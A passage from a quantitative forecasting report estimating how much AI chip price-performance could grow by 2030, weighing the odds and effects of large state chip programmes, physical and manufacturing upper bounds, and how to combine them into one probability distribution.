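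Proposals for a national AI project are larger but vaguer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and establish control over it worldwide. Barnett and Scher oppose this because it could lead to war or to losing control of the AI. Such a project would probably start by buying or requisitioning existing chips, so it would count as a programme here only if it also paid for better chips or cheaper manufacturing.

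China has the clearest motive to pay for manufacturing technology, because US export controls restrict its access to the best AI chips and the machines that make them. METI put China's first national chip fund at 138.7 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) and local governments' chip funds at 333 billion yuan ($49.4 billion) in 2017. A third national fund followed in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Spending the whole third fund on chip research over five years would add nearly 10% to the world's chip research spending, which would raise M by 2% to 3% if the results reached every chipmaker. But these funds also buy factories and shares in companies, and China's rivals would not get the results.

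METI compares subsidies worth 1.3% to 4.1% of Chinese chip companies' sales between 2009 and 2017 with at most 0.5% for the Japanese companies in the VLSI era. The comparison is misleading because the Japanese companies' sales also included computers, televisions and power equipment. Sigurdson calculates that the VLSI project's funds were worth 3% to 4% of the companies' chip sales, which is within the Chinese range.

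Lithography is China's hardest problem. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and it can't export them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers were testing a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Success would mainly let China do what TSMC already does. Dean expected Chinese chips to stay about three years behind NVIDIA's, so M could fall if Chinese buyers switched to them at similar prices.

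China could still have a large effect, as it did in the solar industry. If state-backed firms built too many factories and exported AI chips at thin margins, they would force down NVIDIA's 75% margin. China would first have to make competitive chips in large volumes, which seems unlikely before 2030.

It's hard to say how much factory subsidies cut costs by giving chipmakers production experience. The slides *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors* point out that nobody has produced rigorous evidence on this kind of learning in the industry since a 1994 study of memory chips, although governments often use learning to justify their support.

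### How much the baseline already includes

All of these efforts were under way while Epoch AI measured price-performance growth of 49% a year, so treating them as a new programme would count them twice. The baseline also assumes that they keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that if current trends continue, there will be computing clusters that cost about $200 billion each by 2030, and the world's stock of AI computing will grow 2.3-fold a year until then. An announcement of a $200 billion data centre for 2030 would therefore not justify raising a forecast of M.

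More spending doesn't necessarily bring faster improvement either. Dean forecasts that spending on AI data centres will grow from $400 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2027, while the cost of owning an H100's worth of computing falls from $25,000 to $15,000. Computing per dollar therefore improves by 29% a year, slightly below the lower of the two baseline rates for M, even though spending more than doubles.

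Commercial research is harder to account for. NVIDIA's quarterly operating expenses rose by about $3.3 billion over the past year, or $13 billion annualised, although not all of that is research. This one company may have added more to the world's hardware research in a year than the CHIPS Act provides for it in total. If NVIDIA and its competitors keep expanding research much faster than the 7% a year that the baseline needs, M could exceed 5.4 without any strategic programme. This is a reason to favour the upper half of the baseline, but it doesn't make a programme more likely.

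The baseline would be too high if the present boom ended. A government that stepped in after investors lost confidence might spend $100 billion a year and only replace research that companies had cut. Such a programme would maintain the trend without pushing M above it.

### From decision to chips in volume

Past programmes took three to eight years to affect what buyers could get. The VLSI project began in 1976, and METI's count of products based on it starts in 1983. SEMATECH's founders acted in 1987, and the two-year cycle began about eight years later, which was three years after the 1992 plan. Sequencing costs broke from their trend three years after the grants.

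A programme that used existing manufacturing methods could move faster. Designing a complex chip and building a factory each take roughly two years, and they can happen at the same time. Expanding existing production lines is even quicker. Dean cites reports that TSMC expanded its capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024.

The first shipments then take time to change the average. Blackwell's share of spending on AI chips took a year to rise from 20% to 79%. M depends on what buyers get at the end of 2030, so a new chip has to be on sale by about the end of 2029. Someone therefore has to decide to fund it by the end of 2027. A decision in 2028 could still help by lowering margins or improving an existing design.

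These delays also limit what a repeat of SEMATECH could do. If a similar effort started in early 2027 and shortened the cycle after three years, as the 1992 plan may have done, M would include only one year of faster growth. Growing at 41% instead of 26% for that year is a gain of 12%.

### What makes a programme more or less likely

Rivalry has prompted most programmes of this kind. The United States launched a $1 billion computing initiative in 1983 and Britain launched the Alvey programme in 1984, both in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project and years before it proved disappointing. SEMATECH and JESSI were responses to Japan's VLSI project. Governments reacted to what they feared a rival would achieve, so programmes tend to come in clusters. If China or the United States announced a qualifying programme, a forecaster should raise their estimate of the chance of a second one several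 times.

Export controls give China more reason to run a programme but make it harder to carry out, because Chinese engineers have to replace machines and parts that other chipmakers can buy. The controls also reduce the programme's effect on M, since Chinese discoveries are less likely to reach TSMC or NVIDIA. For the United States, the controls partly substitute for a programme of its own, because slowing a rival costs the government much less than doubling the world's chip research.

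Epoch AI reports that the leading AI companies' revenue had been tripling each year. That growth makes the potential gains look larger to a government, but it also gives private investors reason to pay for the research themselves. Epoch's list of the most credible reasons AI might depart from its current trend includes investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research, but not a state chip programme.

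Political support can also disappear partway through a programme. JESSI nearly collapsed in 1991 after the European Commission cut its contribution and Philips withdrew from most of the work. American complaints about unfair trade helped prevent a second stage of the VLSI project. Barnett and Scher argue for an international halt to frontier AI, with controls on specialised chips. Such a halt would remove much of the reason for a programme. They also describe a world in which countries threaten sabotage to slow each other's AI projects, and large chip factories would be obvious targets.

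Secrecy matters less for M than for a forecast of military power. A government could hide early research, but a chip that changes the average price has to reach many buyers, and the factories, machine orders and recruitment needed to produce it are hard to hide. The larger danger is that a programme stays secret for its first year or two, and a forecaster in 2028 wrongly concludes that none exists.

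### A probability for the worked case

The answer depends heavily on what counts. For the worked case, a qualifying programme has to meet four conditions:

- One government, alliance or firm spends at least $100 billion a year, in 2025 dollars, on better AI chips or cheaper ways to make them.
- The money comes on top of plans that were public at the end of 2026.
- Spending starts between January 2027 and December 2028.
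- If the sponsor is a firm, it budgets for a loss on the effort, as a rough test of strategic motive.

Buying existing chips doesn't count towards the $100 billion, a sum chosen to match the doubling of research in the previous section.

Nine smaller programmes started in the 51 years from 1976 to 2026: the VLSI project, the Fifth Generation, the American and British responses of 1983 and 1984, SEMATECH, JESSI, its successor MEDEA in 1997, China's national chip fund and the CHIPS Act. That is a rate of 18% a year, or a 30% chance that at least one more starts within two years. But a programme that adds $10 billion a year to research from 2027 would raise M by only about 3%, which is too little to model separately.

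None of the nine doubled the world's hardware research. Two American programmes did reach Apollo's scale: Apollo itself and the Manhattan Project. Two in the 87 years from 1940 to 2026 is a rate of 2.3% a year for any technology. Three adjustments turn this into a rate for AI chips:

yearly rate = 2/87 × countries × rivalry × share

The number of countries is 2, since China can now afford a programme of this size. The rivalry factor reflects how much more likely such programmes are now than in an average year since 1940, a period that already includes a world war and the Cold War. The share is the chance that the money would go mainly to chip technology rather than to existing chips, power stations, AI models or some other field. At a yearly rate r, the probability that at least one programme starts within T years is 1 − e^(−rT).

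| Estimate | Rivalry | Share | Yearly rate | Starts in 2027–28 | Starts by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9% | 2% | 4% |
| **Central** | **3** | **0.3** | **4.1%** | **8%** | **15%** |
| High | 5 | 0.6 | 13.8% | 24% | 42% |

The worked case uses 8%, split about equally between starts in 2027 and 2028. The last column covers the broader question of whether any such programme begins this decade, but programmes that start in 2029 or 2030 come too late to raise M much.

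The rivalry factor and the share are judgements. The starting rate is also uncertain because it is based on only two events, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 7.2% a year. As a rough check, a separate count found no qualifying programmes for computing hardware in 51 years. That is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate up to about 6% a year, or an 11% chance in two years. The central estimate is within that limit, but the high estimate is plausible only if conditions have changed a great deal.

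Conditions may now favour a strategic programme. As a share of GDP, four companies' yearly capital spending is already several times Apollo's, so $100 billion no longer looks extravagant beside the industry it would support. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, which shows it is willing to intervene directly in chipmaking. China has raised large chip funds repeatedly for more than a decade, and export controls limit what it can buy abroad. If either country starts a programme, the experience of the 1980s suggests that the other could follow within a year or two.

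The same boom also supports an estimate of 2%. When private firms already spend this much, a government can get more AI by ordering chips, approving power lines or restricting a rival's imports than by funding research that will produce results after the next election. A government would also struggle to spend $100 billion a year usefully on a programme, because it would have to hire from the same small pool of engineers as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. For the programme to count in the worked case, a government that has announced nothing like it would have to design, fund and start it within two years.

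The arguments about engineers and timing justify a central estimate well below the middle of the range. A budget request or law that assigns at least $50 billion a year to chip research would be a good reason to raise the estimate towards 24%. If neither appears by the end of 2027, the estimated chance of a start in 2028 should fall below 4%.

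## Deciding whether an upper bound can be justified

Production costs and manufacturing lead times justify an upper bound of about 130 on M for 2030, but only if several premises about chips and prices are true. Physics doesn't rule out any value that a forecaster would seriously consider for that year.

The baseline's upper tail thins so slowly that the average of M is infinite unless the forecaster sets an upper bound. Discarding outcomes above 100 gives an average of 8.2, and discarding only those above 100,000 gives 9.4, so the average depends little on where the forecaster puts the bound. The 99th percentile is more sensitive to that choice, at least in the wider versions of the baseline.

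### Impossible, impossible by 2030, or too unlikely to model

A hard bound is a claim that no higher value is possible. Justifying one requires a physical law and a precise statement of the measure and devices the bound covers. For instance, a limit on operations per joule isn't a limit on operations per dollar.

A dated bound is a claim that price-performance cannot exceed a certain value by a given year. It rests on practical evidence about which designs are in development, how long factories take to build and what chips cost to make. A dated bound can be far below the hard bound, but it applies only until that year, because showing that nobody can build a chip by 2030 doesn't rule out building it by 2040.

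A forecaster may also leave out high values because they seem too unlikely to matter. This decision about the forecast depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose an M above 20 would cost a planner 1 million dollars and an M above 130 would cost 100 million. The baseline gives these outcomes probabilities of about 8% and 0.3%. The planner can't ignore the less likely outcome, because its expected loss is roughly 300,000 dollars, compared with 80,000 for the other.

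People often support one of these claims with evidence for another. The laws of thermodynamics don't rule out an M of 100, and we can't conclude that physics forbids such a chip just because it is missing from today's product plans.

### How much energy an operation needs

The best-known physical limit on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

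E ≥ k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

A rough research note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), converts this into a limit on arithmetic. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least 8 bits. Assuming 10 bits, to allow for intermediate steps, gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ that today's chips achieve. The allowance for intermediate steps is a guess, so the limit depends partly on an assumption about circuits.

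Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a lower limit for conventional chips. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They calculated the energy per operation as

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy for switching transistors. Q is the energy per switch, which must be 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum for the chip to store bits reliably. N is the number of switches per operation. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any time, so N is at least 30. Control circuits could raise N to 3,000. The second term is the energy for charging wires, where C is their capacitance per metre, L is the length of wire per switch and V is the voltage.

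Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range and drew values from it at random. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. In calculating their published range for the wires, they seem to have multiplied by the voltage once instead of squaring it. Squaring it raises the top of that range from 1.3 × 10¹⁸ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ but probably changes the combined estimate by less than one standard deviation.

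NVIDIA's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the limit, Ho and colleagues assume that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. The 16-bit limit is then a sixteenth of the 4-bit limit, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

The factor of 207 is a median estimate of the hard bound, so there is a 50% chance that the true bound is higher. Someone who wanted to be 95% sure of not setting the bound too low would multiply by another 14, giving about 2,900 times the H100.

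Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, hardware would reach the median estimate of the limit, a 207-fold gain over the H100, 16 years after that chip's 2022 release, in about 2038. If the limit is one standard deviation lower or higher, reaching it would take 11 or 21 years. If the uncertainty is normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 6% chance that the limit would stop this trend before the end of 2030. The limit is therefore a small reason to expect slower progress in a 2030 forecast, and it doesn't provide a useful upper bound on fast progress.

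A limit on energy efficiency does not directly limit M, because M measures price-performance without counting electricity. A chip with the same performance and energy efficiency could sell for half the price, which would double its price-performance.

### Rebuilding the *GATE* ceiling

*GATE* converts the energy limit into a limit on cost. It sets the maximum hardware efficiency at 10²³ operations per year per dollar, and the calculation has four steps:

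1. Take an energy efficiency of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.
2. Assume that electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 × 10⁶ joules, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules.
3. Multiply the two. The joules cancel, leaving 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations per dollar, which *GATE* rounds to 10²⁴.
4. Spread the operations over a ten-year hardware life, which gives 10²³ operations per year per dollar.

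The starting value and the ceiling have the same units, but they use different costs and number formats. *GATE* gets its starting value of 10¹⁸ by dividing the number of 16-bit operations an H100 can perform in a year by the chip's purchase price, leaving out electricity. The ceiling counts 4-bit operations and includes only the cost of electricity, not the chip.

A fairer comparison counts both hardware and electricity costs and uses 16 bits throughout. Ho and colleagues put an H100's price at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Running at full speed for those five years, it would perform about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of total cost. The ceiling at 16 bits is 1.1 × 10²³ operations per dollar, which leaves room for about a 23,000-fold improvement, compared with *GATE*'s 100,000-fold. If electricity stays at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the possible improvement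 falls to about 2,300-fold.

None of these corrections makes the ceiling useful for 2030. The number of years needed to grow from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ at 49% a year is

ln(100,000) ÷ ln(1.49) = 29

Starting from the end of 2025, price-performance would reach the ceiling in about 2054. *GATE* allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way, so the wait could be as short as 17 years or as long as 40. Even if the ceiling applied to M, it would only rule out values above 100,000, which already have a probability of about one in a million under the baseline.

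The ceiling affects near-term forecasts in *GATE* because the model slows growth as hardware approaches its maximum. It multiplies the growth rate by the remaining fraction of the original distance to that maximum, measured in logarithms. With this slowdown, growth that would otherwise stay at 40% a year gives an M of 4.8 instead of 5.4. But the immediate start of the slowdown is an assumption. A technology could equally well grow at a steady rate until shortly before its limit, so the worked case leaves the median at 5.4.

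### Cotra's cap

Cotra's 2020 forecast has a similar ceiling. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes it as having operations per dollar double every 2.5 years and level off after six orders of magnitude of progress by 2100. Her starting value for 2025 is 4.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, so the ceiling is 4 × 10²³, within a factor of five of the figure in step 3 of the *GATE* calculation. Reaching that ceiling would take 50 years if the doubling time stayed at 2.5 years.

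The two figures are close, but the reasoning behind them differs. Six orders of magnitude is half the progress that computing made in the 60 years before Cotra's forecast, so her cap looks more like a judgement about a plausible slowdown than a physical limit. The cap is also sensitive to the starting value. When Cotra raised that value 9.5-fold in 2022, keeping the cap at the same absolute level would have meant reaching it eight years earlier.

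Cotra's reasoning suggests that price-performance could keep improving for a while after transistors stop improving, because the end of that progress could itself make chips cheaper. She described how hardware might improve about 144-fold in 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3, chip designs for deep learning a factor of 6, and cheaper computing the remaining factor of 8. Computing would get cheaper because, with slower improvement, companies could spread research costs over more chips and buyers could use each chip for longer.

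### A dated bound for M

A useful upper bound for 2030 has to be based on the chips that companies can design, manufacture and sell by then. A new chip has to be on sale by about the end of 2029 to have much effect on M, so its manufacturing process must already be in development.

The table lists five premises. Each limits how much one factor could improve between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030, and the product of these limits is the upper bound.

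| Premise | Largest gain allowed |
|---|---|
| No supplier sells chips below production cost | 6.5 |
| Production cost per unit of chip area, including memory and packaging, doesn't fall | 1 |
| At most three new manufacturing generations arrive, each adding 70% to operations per unit of area | 4.9 |
| Better designs at most double operations per unit of area again | 2 |
| Chips use numbers of at least 2 bits | 2 |
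| **Bound on M** | **About 130** |

Without a subsidy, a supplier can't sell chips below production cost for long, so that cost sets a floor on prices. Selling a B200 at cost would improve its price-performance by up to about sixfold. Google's v6e, sold at cost, would offer 5.4 to 6.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. The table uses 6.5.

The premise about production cost is weaker. A designer who removed most of a chip's memory could nearly halve its component costs without reducing its peak speed. Production cost also includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers. Those profits could shrink if today's shortage turned into a glut.

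The 70% gain per manufacturing generation comes from Dean, who projects that NVIDIA's Rubin chip will be 2.4 times as fast as the B200. He attributes a factor of 1.2 to a larger chip, 1.7 to TSMC's newer process and 1.1 to other improvements. The fastest pace the industry has sustained is one generation every two years, which would fit only two and a half generations into five years, so assuming three is generous. Three generations at 70% each give a factor of 4.9, slightly more than five years of Dean's overall trend for chip efficiency, 35% a year.

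Narrower formats get their own row because measuring in bit-operations doesn't fully cancel their effect. If the size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume, then halving the bits lets four times as many multipliers fit in the same area. Operations per second quadruple, and bit-operations per second double. The B300 already achieves part of this gain, performing 3.1 times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8. The table allows for one more halving, from 4 bits to 2.

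### What factory capacity adds

M would reach 130 only if suppliers had no pricing power at all, and the supply of chips makes that unlikely. Price-performance is the total performance sold divided by the total spent, so

M = growth in performance sold ÷ growth in spending

Dean projects that AI chip production, measured by area, will grow from the equivalent of 9 million H100-sized chips in 2025 to 25 million in 2027. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit production during that time. He expects raw capacity for each to double every year, but harder manufacturing reduces the effective growth of chip production to about 65% a year.

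Wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, become the constraint later. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two relevant production lines. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, the share would be no more than about 40% in 2027. That would leave less capacity to take from other products, and Dean expects wafer supply to slow the growth of AI chip production to about 25% a year.

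Three years of 25% annual growth would bring production to about 49 million H100-sized chips in 2030, 5.4 times the 2025 level. If each unit of area also performed 19.7 times as many bit-operations, the table's maximum, total performance sold would be about 107 times higher. M could then reach 130 only if buyers spent less on AI chips than they did at the end of 2025.

NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was 107.6 billion dollars in the quarter to October 2026, whereas buyers spent 60 billion on all AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Even if a fifth of NVIDIA's revenue was for networking and other equipment, spending on AI chips has grown 1.4-fold. If it stays at that level until 2030, M can't exceed about 75.

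The tighter bound of 75 depends on production forecasts from April 2025 and on continued demand, which could collapse. If investors lost confidence in AI, spending would fall just when factory capacity was at its largest, and suppliers might well sell at close to cost. A programme could also build more factories. If production grew 65% a year until 2030, the capacity limit would rise to about 170, and the cost-based bound of 130 would again be lower. The worked case therefore uses 130 and treats 75 as the bound if demand holds up and wafers remain scarce.

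### New kinds of computer

A forecaster can't treat the limit for conventional chips as a limit for computing in general. Ho and colleagues exclude from their analysis chips that compute with light or analogue signals and chips that combine memory and logic. They also exclude reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and could recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. Landauer's limit applies only to irreversible operations, so, as Forethought notes, reversible computers could be more efficient than it allows.

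*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* makes a broader version of this objection. Each type of hardware improves along an S-shaped curve, so a trend or limit estimated from GPUs won't account for whatever replaces them. The post's long-run curve implies that price-performance currently doubles in about 0.93 years and that this doubling time keeps shrinking. If it stayed at 0.93 years, M would be about 42.

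For 2030, the answer to this objection is that a new type of machine would have to go from the laboratory to a large share of sales within four years, and the first version of a technology usually has little practical value. None of the 24 chips behind Epoch's price series is optical, analogue or reversible, and Ho and colleagues describe the reversible approach as very challenging to build in ordinary digital chips. A surprise is more likely to come from hardware that already sells in large numbers for another purpose, as GPUs did before researchers used them for AI. This argument about timing is no longer a good answer beyond about 2035.

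### Limits that didn't hold

Failed predictions that progress would soon end are a good reason to distrust new ones. In the early 2000s, the chip industry's roadmap projected that leakage, the current that escapes through transistors even when they aren't switching, would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade. Leakage had grown from about 0.01% to roughly 10% of the power used for switching. But Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 study that put leakage at under 2% of a processor's energy use. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, later cut leakage by orders of magnitude.

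That prediction extrapolated a problem with existing transistors, but engineers changed the transistor. Landauer's principle doesn't depend on a particular transistor, but most of the inputs to the 207-fold estimate do. The minimum voltage, for example, depends partly on how far engineers can reduce leakage.

A limit can also be correct without constraining AI chips. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* puts the limit for GPUs, without a change of paradigm, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ single-precision (32-bit) operations per second. Dean gives the B200's speed as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. By the rule that doubling the bits halves the speed, its tensor cores would perform about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ at 32 bits, which is above the limit. If the limit was for ordinary 32-bit circuits, it doesn't apply to tensor cores, which use fewer bits for the numbers they multiply. But AI developers use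 the tensor cores, so a limit on ordinary circuits doesn't help forecast the computing they can buy.

Number formats cause the same difficulty for energy limits. If energy per operation scales with the square of bit width, going from 4 bits to 1 would allow 16 times as many operations per joule. A stated maximum is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the number format, although the gains must end at one bit. If 1-bit chips dominated the market by 2030, the bound on M would double to about 260.

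### Subsidy and the choice of measure

Price-performance has no upper bound when it is measured by the price a buyer pays, because a government could give chips away and make it infinite. Production cost can be a floor on price only because M excludes subsidies. A state-backed company that deliberately sold at a loss could push prices below that floor without any official subsidy, so a forecaster would have to treat its losses as a subsidy.

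Including electricity in the measure restores a limit, as long as buyers pay their own power bills. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an owner who got an H100 for free would still pay $3,000 for electricity out of the original $33,000 total, so performance per dollar would rise 11-fold. If energy efficiency also improved 40% a year for five years, the total gain would be about 59-fold.

| Measure | Limit by the end of 2030 | Limit at any date |
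|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule, conventional chips | None that constrains a forecast | About 207 times the H100, uncertain by a factor of five |
| M (unsubsidised chip price) | About 130, if all five premises hold | None from energy physics |
| Chip price after subsidy | None | None |
| Chips plus electricity, with power unsubsidised | About 59-fold, for a chip with the H100's cost breakdown | About 10²³ operations per year per dollar, uncertain by a factor of 100 |

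The figures tied to a specific date need recalculating for any other horizon. For the end of 2032, a fourth manufacturing generation would raise the bound on M to about 220, and designers would have two more years to find an improvement larger than a doubling.

### The probability to leave above 130

If the premises were certain, the probability above 130 would be zero. Since they aren't, it is

P(M > 130) = P(at least one premise fails) × P(M > 130, given a failure)

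The premise about design is the most doubtful. At the rate of about 6% a year estimated earlier, there is a 16% chance that another jump like the one that came with tensor cores will happen by the end of 2029. A glut of memory, a price war between state-backed suppliers or a rapid move to 1-bit arithmetic could make other premises false. One-third is a reasonable estimate of the chance that at least one premise fails.

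A failure alone wouldn't take M past 130. If a new design raised operations per unit of area sixfold instead of twofold, the bound would rise to about 390, but M would still reach 130 only if several of the other factors were near their limits at once, including margins close to zero across the whole market. A 1% chance of that seems generous, and multiplying it by one-third gives about 0.3%.

The baseline already gives M only a 0.3% chance of exceeding 130, so the bound leaves it unchanged. The bound does change the version with K at 0.45, which gives a 1.7% chance. Reducing that chance to 0.3%, and scaling up the probability of lower values to compensate, lowers the 99th percentile of M from 204 to about 100 and the chance that M exceeds 50 from 6% to 4%. The same bound applies if a programme starts, because its premises already allow for sales at cost and unusually fast manufacturing progress.

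The one-third and the 1% are judgements, and even someone who trusts every premise would be mistaken to put no probability above the bound. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, finds that she was close on the growth of operations per dollar but assumed that algorithms would improve about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Largely because of that input, her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines for advanced AI as short as today's median forecast. The review quotes the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who criticised the model as overconfident because it treated core inputs as single fixed values. The bound of 130 is also a product of fixed values, and replacing each with a range would make the probability decline gradually around 130 instead of dropping sharply there.

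## Combining the parts into one forecast and checking it

Allowing for a strategic programme barely changes the forecast for M. The chance that M exceeds 50 rises from 1.4% to 1.5%, and the 99th percentile rises from 61 to 63. A programme would change the forecast far more if it were more likely or more effective than the evidence suggests, so a forecaster needs to know how the upper tail depends on those two inputs.

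### The mixture

Let p be the probability of a programme, B(x) the baseline's chance that M exceeds x, and G(x) the chance that M exceeds x if there is a programme. Then

P(M > x) = (1 − p) × B(x) + p × G(x)

If the programme multiplies every outcome by E, then G(x) = B(x/E).

In this invented example, baseline outcomes are multiples of their median, and their natural logarithms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.84, close to the spread already estimated for M. The baseline's 95th percentile is e^(0.84 × 1.645) = 4.0 and its 99th is e^(0.84 × 2.326) = 7.1. The combined forecast adds a 10% chance of a programme with a fivefold effect.

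No simple formula gives the percentiles of the mixture, so the forecaster tries values of x until the total chance of a higher outcome is right. At 6.45, that chance is 1.3% under the baseline and 38% under the programme. The total is 0.9 × 1.3% + 0.1 × 38%, or 5%, so the 95th percentile is about 6.5. At 15, the chances are 0.06% and 9.6%, and the total is 1%, so the 99th percentile is about 15. Including the programme doubles the 99th percentile but raises the median only 11%. About 94% of the futures above 15 contain the programme, although only 10% of all futures do.

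Averaging the percentiles themselves, by taking 90% of 7.1 and 10% of 35, puts the 99th percentile at 9.9, which is a third too low. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), averaging percentiles gives a narrower distribution than averaging probabilities, which gives a mixture, also called a linear pool.

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that a linear pool of two calibrated forecasts is too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses adjusted pools that avoid this. The proof applies to rival forecasts of the same outcome, such as two experts' distributions for M. The programme mixture combines forecasts for two different futures, only one of which will happen, so its width is correct if p, B and G are correct.

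### The worked case

For M, the baseline is the t distribution with a median of 5.4. The chance of a programme is 8%, split equally between starts in 2027 and 2028. A 2028 start multiplies M by 1.12 and a 2027 start usually multiplies it by 1.24. The estimate for 2027 also included a 5% chance of an effect above 3, which a fivefold effect represents here. That leaves four futures:

- no programme, with a probability of 92%
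- a 2028 start with an effect of 1.12, at 4%
- a 2027 start with an effect of 1.24, at 3.8%
- a 2027 start with an effect of 5, at 0.2%

| | No programme | Programme | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 92% | 8% | 100% |
| 5th percentile | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Median | 5.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 95th percentile | 26 | 34 | 26 |
| 99th percentile | 61 | 84 | 63 |
| Chance above 20 | 7.8% | 11.8% | 8.1% |
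| Chance above 50 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance above 130 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The dated bound leaves a 0.3% probability of values above 130, and the programme column has slightly more than that. Applying the bound lowers the column's 99th percentile from 84 to 77, but the combined forecast's 99th percentile stays at 63.

The calculation assumes that a programme is equally likely whether ordinary progress is fast or slow. If governments tend to step in when progress stalls, the figures in the programme column are too high. Suppose that in the futures where a government acts, the median M would have been only 4.0 without a programme. Multiplying it by the programme's effect of 1.24 gives 5.0, which is still below the baseline's 5.4. M would then be lower in futures with a programme, even though the programme raised it.

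### Counting each break once

The baseline already allows for past breaks, because Farmer and Lafond's records contain several. Their 37 years of DRAM costs span SEMATECH's federal funding, so the noise in that record includes any effect the consortium had on prices. In the worked case, p covers only programmes of at least $100 billion a year, because the records contain none that large, so a $5 billion chip fund belongs in the baseline.

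The jump that came with NVIDIA's tensor cores, 4.2 times a normal year's growth, shows how large the error from double counting can be. If q is the yearly chance of such a jump and J is its size, adding it to the model raises the variance of the yearly change by

q(1 − q)(ln J)² = 0.06 × 0.94 × 1.44² = 0.117

With K at 0.3, the new standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.117), or 0.45. Adding tensor-core jumps to the ordinary version of the baseline thus gives about the same result as using the wide version, which has K at 0.45. Adding the jumps again to the wide version raises K to 0.57 and the 99th percentile of M from 204 to about 520.

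The forecaster can handle such jumps consistently in two ways. The first is to keep them in the record when estimating K and not model them separately. The second is to remove them from the record, estimate K from the remaining data, and add them back with their own probability. The second method suits cases where the probability of a break has changed since the record ended.

Averaging the results for K at 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 would also partly double-count the uncertainty about K, because the baseline already allows for it by using a t distribution. The three results are more useful as alternatives that show how far the forecast could move.

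### How the answer depends on p and the effect

The next table gives the 95th and then the 99th percentile of M for programmes with a single fixed effect. Without a programme, these percentiles are 26 and 61. The probabilities are a hypothetical 2% and the worked case's central and high estimates. The table leaves out the bound.

| Chance of a programme | Effect of 1.24 | Effect of 3 | Effect of 10 |
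|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26, 61 | 27, 65 | 31, 93 |
| 8% | 26, 62 | 31, 77 | 55, 170 |
| 24% | 27, 65 | 42, 103 | 114, 290 |

Tripling the probability of a programme barely changes the forecast if the programme's effect is 1.24, but it raises the 99th percentile by a third if the effect is 3. A forecaster unsure of both inputs should therefore refine the estimate of the effect first, because a precise probability adds almost nothing when the effect is small.

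A programme with a 2% chance cannot move the 95th percentile far. 5% of futures lie above the 95th percentile, and the programme can account for at most 2 of those 5 percentage points. At least 3 must come from the baseline, so the baseline must have at least a (5% − 2%) ÷ 98%, or 3.1%, chance of exceeding the new percentile. In the baseline, M has a 3.1% chance of exceeding about 33, so the new 95th percentile cannot be higher than that, even if the programme made computing free.

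The 99th percentile has no such ceiling, because the programme's 2% probability is greater than the 1% of futures above that percentile. If the programme has a tenfold effect, the 99th percentile rises from 61 to 93, and the programme accounts for just over half of the futures above 93. Publishing only a 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, would therefore hide most of the disagreement about an unlikely but powerful programme.

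The choice of K still affects M more than the programme does. Raising K from 0.15 to 0.45 increases the baseline's 99th percentile for M from 18 to 204.

### Cutting off the tail or letting it thin

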